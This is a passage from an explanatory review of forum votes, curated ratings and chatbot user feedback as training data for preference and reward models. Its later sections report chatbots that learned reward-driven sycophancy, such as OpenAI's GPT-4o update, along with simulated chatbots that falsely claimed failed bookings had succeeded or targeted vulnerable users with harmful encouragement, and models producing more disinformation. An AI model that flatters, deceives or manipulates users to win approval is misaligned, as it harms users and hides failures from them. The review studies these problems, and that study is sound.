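| Quora | 60.2 | 57.7 | 69.0 |
| Stack Exchange | 62.8 | 62.1 | 84.4 |
| Stack Exchange, mathematics only | 62.9 | 62.0 | 83.3 |
| Curated data (ArmoRM) | 60.2 | 64.3 | 89.8 |

RewardBench is a standard test with 2,985 pairs of responses covering chat, safety, mathematics and coding. Reddit votes were little better than guessing at predicting which responses chatbot users preferred. Stack Exchange votes predicted these preferences slightly better than ArmoRM did, but were worse on the other two tests in the table.

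The comparison with ArmoRM isn't fair, because ArmoRM started from a Llama model and trained on different amounts of data. *WorldPM* also reports a fairer comparison, between two Qwen models of the same size. The one trained on roughly 7,000 pairs from HelpSteer2, a curated dataset, predicted 62.1% of chatbot users' choices, and the one trained on 800,000 Stack Exchange pairs predicted 62.8%. On this test, a small set of careful ratings was about as useful as a hundred times as many vote labels.

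The gap between Reddit and Stack Exchange is larger than the gap between votes and curated data, so the choice of forum matters a great deal. Wang, Lin and colleagues attribute the difference between the forums to Stack Exchange's stricter moderation. The purpose of each site probably matters too, since people go to Stack Exchange to get a problem solved, while Reddit users may upvote a joke. The researchers picked their pairs without a timing rule like Stanford's, so Reddit's low scores may partly reflect which comments appeared first.

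The size of the vote margin mattered less than one would expect from Cho and colleagues' argument. Stack Exchange pairs one or two votes apart predicted chatbot users' choices as well as pairs at least 11 votes apart, although they scored about five points lower on RewardBench.

### Answer quality or values

Surprisingly, the table shows that a model trained on mathematics threads, which contain nothing about abortion, loyalty or parking, predicted chatbot users' choices as well as one trained on the whole of Stack Exchange. One question in the training data is whether every continuous function on the rational numbers extends to a continuous function on the real numbers. Readers gave 16 votes to an answer with a simple counterexample, a function that jumps at the square root of 2, and 6 to a vaguer answer that began with "Yes".

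Wang, Lin and colleagues conclude that human preferences carry over from one subject to another. A narrower reading fits the evidence at least as well. What carries over is probably the ability to recognise a good answer, one that addresses the question, is correct and explains why. People want such answers in mathematics, plumbing and legal advice. A model that learned to recognise them from mathematics threads would do well on any test where most choices depend on that ability, without having learned anything about how people rank honesty against kindness.

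The researchers then trained models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on 15 million Stack Exchange pairs. As training went on, models of every size got steadily better at spotting responses that were well written but wrong or irrelevant, which suggests they were learning more than style. On questions with right answers, such as mathematics and coding problems, the smallest model didn't improve, while the largest improved on every test.

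The subjective tests used choices by chatbot users, ratings by trained annotators, and judgments by GPT-4. With more forum votes, results on these tests soon stopped improving or even got worse, and the 72-billion-parameter model did no better than the 7-billion-parameter one.

Style explains part of this. Longer answers usually beat shorter ones on Stack Exchange, and the models quickly learned to rely on length. Early in training, they picked the winner in 82% of the pairs where the longer answer had won, but only 57% of those where the shorter one had. Most of the later progress was on pairs where the shorter answer had won, as the models gradually stopped relying on length. Chatbot users and GPT-4 still favoured longer answers, which made the better-trained models look worse. When the researchers corrected for length and formatting, the largest model generally beat the 7-billion-parameter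 one on the subjective tests. But training on more votes still brought no improvement, and the researchers suspect that the votes conflict with some other preference in those tests.

When the researchers combined votes with curated data, the votes also helped most with factual tasks. They trained one copy of the largest model on HelpSteer2 alone and another on Stack Exchange votes and then HelpSteer2. Training on votes first raised accuracy on a mathematics test from 69.9% to 77.2%, but raised accuracy in predicting chatbot users' choices only from 64.8% to 66.7%.

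These results suggest that models learn much more about answer quality than about values from votes, but the evidence is indirect. The subjective tests cover chatbot responses of all kinds, and none of them isolates moral or political disagreements. The researchers scaled up training only on Stack Exchange votes, so they can't show what a model would learn from 15 million votes on political or moral forums.

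In a side experiment, Wang, Lin and colleagues used an existing reward model to find pairs of responses that it ranked differently from the voters, then trained a new model on those votes alone. When trained on the votes with the strongest disagreement, the new model scored the better response higher on RewardBench only 16% of the time. It had learned a consistent preference nearly opposite to the usual one. Developers often discard such votes as noise, but the researchers argue that they express genuine preferences. People might upvote a weaker answer because it is kind, funny or loyal to their side. Those votes are bad for training a model to judge answer quality, but they may be among the most informative for studying values.

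### The people who get asked

Curated data also has problems. Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023), in *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, reviewed 95 papers on human feedback for language models. In nearly all of the 50 that used feedback to steer large models, the researchers relied on crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online. In at least 13, the researchers did some of the work themselves, such as writing the principles for a model to follow or judging its responses. Researchers who didn't rate responses could still influence the ratings by writing the guidelines.

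Nvidia's *HelpSteer* (2023) used about 200 raters, all in the United States, who took a training course and a test with 35 sample responses. They had more preparation than any forum voter gets, but they were a small and unusual group. Forum voters take part because they care about the subject, whereas paid raters do it as a job. Raters of a response about cycle lanes are therefore less likely to be there because of strong feelings about cycling, but who they are depends instead on who can get this kind of work.

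Guidelines also limit what the ratings can reveal. The *HelpSteer2* (2024) guidelines reserve the top helpfulness mark for a response "completely aligned with the spirit of what the prompt was asking for". A rater who follows them applies a standard, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that paid raters mostly do. So such curated data mostly teaches answer quality too, and its advantage over votes is that it does so more efficiently.

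Not all curated data has that advantage. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) describe large Llama models trained on three earlier curated datasets, including *HelpSteer*. None got more than 60% on RewardBench's harder chat questions, where guessing would get 50%. A model trained on *HelpSteer2* got more than 80%. Raters also make mistakes when they don't check the details. *WorldPM* includes a case in which a chatbot user preferred a false proof of a claim about divisibility to a response that disproved the claim with a counterexample. The false proof was shorter and more confident, and checking it would have taken a few minutes.

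High agreement in a carefully built dataset can come partly from removing disagreement. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, three to five people rated which response in each pair was better and by how much, from "slightly better" to "much better". Their raw agreement was 0.489 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The researchers then kept the three most similar ratings for each pair, dropped the 10% of pairs on which even these differed widely, and removed the 22% that averaged to a tie. Agreement rose to 0.878, and 7,118 pairs remained.

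Dropping pairs on which raters disagree is sensible when the aim is to recognise a correct answer, because a rater who disagrees with everyone else has often made a mistake. It is a poor way to study values, because thoughtful people can disagree about them without anyone being wrong. If two raters thought Ruth's letter should mention cyclists' safety and two thought it should concentrate on the pharmacy, the pair would probably be dropped.

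The order of the responses may also have influenced the raters, who preferred the second in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. The researchers note that stronger models may have written more of the second responses, so they can't be sure how much of the gap is bias.

### Asking about values more directly

Some researchers have tried to preserve disagreements between people. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,500 people born in 75 countries about their values and what they wanted from AI. The participants then had 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and gave 68,371 ratings. The researchers gave them no definition of a good response and asked them to have some conversations about their values and some about controversial subjects. Each rating is linked to the participant's survey answers, and the British and American samples roughly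 match the census. But the participants overall were disproportionately white, Western and educated, and all spoke English.

Participants largely agreed that AI should be factual, fluent and helpful, with average ratings of 86 to 89 out of 100. They disagreed about whether it should match their values, where the average was 54 and answers were spread widely on both sides. A dataset that records only which response is more helpful would therefore capture what people agree on.

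People's survey answers were only weakly related to the reasons they later gave for choosing responses. Someone could say that factual accuracy mattered most and then choose a response for another reason. The researchers suggest that the conversations, the models or the design of the task may explain this. It is also the familiar gap between what people say they want and what they choose. The gap appeared even though the researchers had asked for both and there was no algorithm designed to capture people's attention.

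Two years later, in *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 of these people each talk to four models without knowing which was which. One was a standard Llama model, and another was a Llama model with a description of the participant in its instructions. The researchers had trained the other two on PRISM ratings, one on everyone's together and one with adjustments for each individual. People preferred both trained models to the other two, but the individual adjustments added very little.

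That could mean people mostly want the same things from a chatbot. It could also mean that about 46 ratings per person are too few to show how people differ, or that the ratings mainly reflected answer quality again.

The trained models were also more flattering, more eager to form a relationship with the user, and wordier, even though the researchers in the original study had told the models to keep responses to 50 words or fewer so that length wouldn't sway the ratings. Kirk, Liu and colleagues worry that people reward such traits in a short test although the traits may harm them over time. Asking people to rate responses therefore has some of the same weakness as measuring engagement, because a rating reflects how a response feels in the moment. In the surveys, people did favour systems that learn their preferences by asking over systems that infer them from demographics or chat history.

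Kirk, Liu and colleagues tested whether a language model could replace human raters, which might save developers money. They gave GPT-4o each participant's profile and ran the same experiment. It reproduced the overall ranking of the four models, but it predicted individual judgments much less well than people's own repeated judgments did. The simulated participants also resembled each other far more than the real ones did, so the simulation lost much of the variation that matters most for studying where people's values differ.

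Even a sincere rater can express a value only if one of the responses on offer reflects it. Zhang, Milli and colleagues made this argument in *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), after surveying 15,000 people in five countries and finding that their preferences varied far more than the responses of 21 language models. If every response to Ruth's question recommends compromise, her choice among them can't show whether she wants compromise. The researchers prompted a model to produce deliberately different responses and used them to collect almost 200,000 comparisons for a dataset called Community Alignment. Forums have an advantage here, since a thread about a cycle lane usually contains people who disagree.

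The "moral graph" of Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, in *What Are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?* (2024), comes closest to asking people for their considered values. A chatbot interviews people about what they think matters in a difficult situation and writes up each answer as a value. Participants then judge whether moving from one value to another would make someone wiser in that situation. Each judgment becomes an arrow in the graph, and the values with the most support rank highest. In a trial with 500 Americans and three divisive questions, including one about abortion, 89% of participants thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value wasn't ranked highest.

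In such an interview, Ruth might start with honesty, because she thinks blunt people are at least honest, and then decide that honesty without contempt is wiser. Upvote counts could not record that change. But the chatbot would choose the words for her value, and she might accept them because they sounded better than her own. Participants may also consider a result fair that they would reject after more thought. The trial covered only three questions, while Wang, Lin and colleagues could draw 15 million pairs from a single network of forums.

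## Chatbot conversations and user ratings as training data

When Ruth asks a chatbot to help with her letter to the council, she has a practical goal and no audience. If the draft leaves out the walking frame, she has good reason to say so. The conversation is therefore good evidence of what she wants from the letter and reveals some of her reasons.

But the chatbot influences what Ruth writes. Suppose it proposes a paragraph about fairness to disabled residents, and she keeps it. An observer can't tell whether fairness was one of her reasons or she just thought the paragraph would persuade councillors. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) found an extreme version of this in *Who's in Charge?*, a software analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. Some users had sent personal messages that Claude drafted and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".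 Ruth's own messages to the chatbot are better evidence of her values than the finished letter, although some of them only answer its questions.

People also come to chatbots for different purposes. Much of the research on these conversations uses two public collections, which *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compares. WildChat contains conversations from people who received free access to ChatGPT in exchange for sharing them. The LMSYS collection comes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous models. A visitor testing models may ask about a cycle lane without caring about the answer, so WildChat probably reflects everyday needs more closely.

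### Thumbs, thanks and complaints

Users give explicit feedback when they press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, and implicit feedback by carrying on the conversation. Liu and colleagues sort complaints into four kinds: the user rephrases the request, says the answer is wrong, says how to correct it, or asks for something it left out. Users also thank the chatbot, or leave. Leaving is the hardest reaction to interpret, because a user who asked for a letter might leave because it is finished or because they have given up and decided to write it themselves.

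Users complain to chatbots much more often than they praise them, but estimates of how often depend on what counts as a complaint. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to sort the messages in WildChat, and labelled 26.5% as new attempts with feedback and 1.25% as praise. The first category covers any message that refined or clarified the request, which includes a lot of ordinary conversation. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) also used a GPT-4 model on WildChat conversations and found a similar share of satisfied messages (1.3%), but only 4.4% that expressed dissatisfaction.

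Software also misses much of the feedback. Liu and colleagues labelled 109 conversations by hand, and a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, found only 36% of the messages they had marked as feedback.

Users' thanks can be a misleading sign of a good response. Liu and colleagues found that the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than random ones. Some users praised the model for complying with requests it should have refused. A developer who rewarded every response that earned thanks would also reward those.

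### Learning from complaints

A user's complaint shows that an answer was bad, but not what a better one would be. In WildFeedback, a dataset of 20,281 preference pairs, Shi and colleagues used the answer that drew the complaint as the rejected one. GPT-4 then summarised what the user seemed to want and wrote the preferred answer, with an added instruction to keep it safe. The user never saw the preferred answer or chose it over the rejected one.

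The researchers trained three small models on these pairs. For comparison, they trained others on requests from the existing dataset UltraFeedback, for which GPT-4 both wrote the answers and picked the better ones. The table gives length-corrected scores on AlpacaEval 2, a standard test in which an AI judge compares answers.

| Model | Before | GPT-4's choices, no user feedback | WildFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
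| Phi 3 | 24.3 | 32.5 | 34.9 |
| Llama 3 | 22.9 | 32.2 | 34.2 |
| Qwen 2 | 28.7 | 40.6 | 39.4 |

Most of the improvement seems to come from GPT-4's answers, since the models improved nearly as much when trained without user feedback. Two models scored about two points higher with WildFeedback than without user feedback, and the third scored one point lower. WildFeedback's advantage was clearer on requests from other dissatisfied users, where Llama 3 trained on it beat the version trained without user feedback 45.5% of the time and lost 38.8%. The WildFeedback version's win rate rose to 50.8% when the judge could see a summary of what each user had wanted.

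Jin and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model rewrite its own answers based on users' feedback, then trained it to prefer the rewrites. They also gave the model a short profile summarising each user's earlier conversations. An AI judge preferred the original Llama's answers to ChatGPT's in 32.5% of comparisons, and the trained model's in 54.9%. But a model trained on rewrites made without the feedback achieved about two-thirds of that gain, reaching 47.3%.

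Ten people who compared answers for the researchers preferred the trained model to the original Llama 72.6% of the time, which suggests that the improvement wasn't just a quirk of the AI judge. The method depended heavily on filtering, though. A reward model helped discard poor examples, including rewrites that it scored below the original answer. Without the filtering, the gain shrank from more than 20 points to 2.5. So the reward model had a large say in which complaints the language model learned from. (Jin and colleagues also report better reasoning after training on feedback, but simulated users supplied that feedback.)

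Liu and colleagues had more mixed results. They asked GPT-4o-mini for new answers to requests that had led to complaints, with and without showing it the complaint, and trained two older models on the answers. Training on answers written with the complaint in view gave better scores in three of four comparisons on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, but worse scores in all four on WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests. In the case with the sharpest contrast, a Mistral model's score rose from 5.8 to 6.3 on MT-Bench but fell from 51.7 to 31.8 on WildBench. WildBench requests tend to spell out what the user wants, and the researchers suggest that a model trained to guess unspoken wishes may follow explicit instructions less closely.

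In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue that user feedback is useful but that AI judges fail to recognize this. They planted errors in good answers, such as swapping a cause with its effect, and asked models to revise the answers. With simulated feedback, a small model fixed 78% of the errors, compared with 43% without. Feedback from real conversations raised its rate from 26% to 53% and a larger model's from 70% to 89%. Yet when the revision made with real feedback solved the problem and the one made without it did not, an AI judge preferred the successful revision 54% of the time for the small model and 34% for the larger one.

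The planted errors are stronger evidence than the real conversations. For the real conversations, software judged whether a revision addressed the complaint, and it agreed only weakly with a human check (0.24 after correction for chance). An answer written with the complaint in view also tends to look more responsive to it. Still, the result casts doubt on studies that rely on AI judges, including some with disappointing results.

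A method from Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, needs neither a rewritten answer nor a rating. Suppose someone asks whether water is wet, requests only a yes or no, and complains when the model adds a sentence. The researchers show the model that complaint and recalculate how likely it would have been to write each word of its original answer. The training signal for a word is

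*A* = ln(probability with the complaint in view / probability without it)

If the probability of an unwanted word falls from 50% to 10%, *A* is ln 0.2, or about −1.6, and training makes that word less likely next time. After training on 14,000 WildChat conversations, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval 2. A smaller Qwen model improved from 37.9 to 46.1, but its score on difficult technical questions fell from 9.0 to 7.8.

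These tests mostly measure how well a model answers requests, and most complaints are about that too. In WildFeedback, the most common reasons for dissatisfaction were that an answer needed revising or got facts wrong. Don-Yehiya and colleagues kept only the roughly 48% of feedback that would apply to anyone who asked the same question. They left out, for example, a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should be vegan. Such a remark might express a value, but a developer who wants a better general-purpose chatbot has good reason to discard it.

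### When approval becomes the goal

Ratings that are only slightly misleading as evidence of what people value can still do a lot of damage when a model is trained to maximize them. In an invented example, half of a chatbot's responses to draft letters are useful criticism and half are empty praise. Users give a thumbs-up to 70% of the criticism and 80% of the praise. The chance that a response with a thumbs-up is empty praise is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.7), or 53%, barely above the 50% for all responses. But a model trained to get as many thumbs-ups as possible should learn to praise every letter. Useful criticism would then fall from half of its responses to none, while its approval rate would rise from 75% to 80%.

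OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

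The updated model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company trusted the results and released it. OpenAI completed the release on April 25 and began withdrawing the update three days later. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The ratings may not have been the only cause, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. User feedback also helped alert the company to the problem.

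Ratings of Claude show a similar pattern. Sharma and colleagues looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions, for example by confirming a persecution theory or declaring a partner "toxic". Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But in a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated interactions, conversations with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average. Approval was below average when users seemed to have already acted on distorted value judgments or choices. Perhaps people rate such advice lower once they have seen its consequences, although the ratings came from different conversations, not from the same users rating twice.

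*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of repeatedly training a chatbot on such ratings, with language models playing the users. In one setting, the chatbot tries to book a ticket and the booking fails, but the user can't see the failure. Admitting the failure tended to earn a bad rating, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip.

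In a therapy setting, the researchers made only 2% of users respond well to harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and gave them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity showed no difference between this chatbot and the original model, since almost nobody in those tests resembled the 2%.

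Adding large amounts of safety data to the training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. When the researchers used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the booking chatbot stopped lying but steered more users away from booking. Williams and colleagues chose situations where they expected trouble, and simulated users may reward manipulation more readily than real ones, so the experiment shows that training on ratings can produce this behaviour, but not how often it would in a real product.

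El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to win over an audience instead of the person they were talking to. Two small models wrote campaign messages for real political candidates and social media posts about real news. GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of twenty people, who chose between pairs of messages. The researchers trained each model on the winning messages, and in a second version also trained it to predict the audience's comments. The table shows how often the audience chose each trained model's messages over those of its original version, and how often GPT-4o found disinformation in the trained model's messages.

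| Model and training | Votes won in elections | Disinformation in campaign messages | Choices won on social media | Disinformation in posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, winning messages | 52.4% | 5.7% → 7.0% | 55.4% | 1.7% → 4.0% |
| Qwen, with comments | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Llama, winning messages | 54.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% | 52.8% | 7.8% → 6.6% |
| Llama, with comments | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

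The paper's abstract pairs a 4.9% gain in votes with a 22.3% rise in disinformation, but those figures come from different models. The Llama model that gained 4.9 points of the vote produced 26% more disinformation, or about 1.3 extra false messages in every hundred. That increase matters because the researchers had told the models to stay truthful, but it is smaller than the percentage suggests. On social media, Llama won more of the audience while its disinformation fell, so pleasing an audience doesn't always require more false claims. The researchers checked the audience against real people only for sales pitches, where 56% of choices favoured the trained model.

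### Whether to blame the conversations or the goal

If people simply liked flattery, a model trained on any record of their preferences would learn to flatter. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) tests this idea on three datasets of human choices. An AI grader judged whether the user's claim was valid and how far each response agreed with it. The table shows how often people preferred the response that agreed more, minus how often they preferred the one that agreed less.

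| User's claim | Anthropic's paid raters | Chatbot Arena visitors | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Invalid claims about morality or relationships | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and some of it is sensible, because a good response to a valid claim should usually agree. The 23.4% figure for Chatbot Arena visitors, who were judging answers to their own questions, is more worrying. If Ruth asks whether all cyclists are selfish, she may well prefer the response that says yes. Participants in Community Alignment, the five-country dataset that Zhang, Milli and colleagues built to capture diverse values, slightly preferred responses that disagreed with such claims, which shows that people don't always choose flattery. Because the datasets also contain different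 questions and responses, we can't tell from the comparison how much of the gap comes from the raters' role.

Chatbots can also become more flattering without any new training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that, across 14 models, placing a matching user profile just before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. Jin and colleagues also gave their model user profiles, but measured how well its answers suited each user, not whether it agreed with users' mistakes. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) offers a theoretical reason to expect flattery even when training doesn't reward agreement. If users are more likely to check answers that surprise them, a company that wants its model to look reliable has an incentive to keep answers close to what users already believe.

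Removing thumbs-ups from training therefore wouldn't end flattery, but treating momentary approval as the goal still seems a bigger mistake than using the conversations at all. A complaint about a missing walking frame identifies something Ruth needs, and a model that learns from it has to fix the letter. A thumbs-up can come from a better letter or from a compliment, and a model trained to get thumbs-ups will use whichever gets them.

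Timing makes this worse, because Ruth rates the letter before the council has read it, just as the simulated traveller rated the chatbot before discovering that there was no ticket. A developer could ask her again a month later, when she knows whether the bays are going in, but training on that answer would reward a model for anything that improved it, including persuasion. If the council said no, a sufficiently persuasive chatbot could keep its good rating by convincing her that the letter was perfect and the councillors were to blame.
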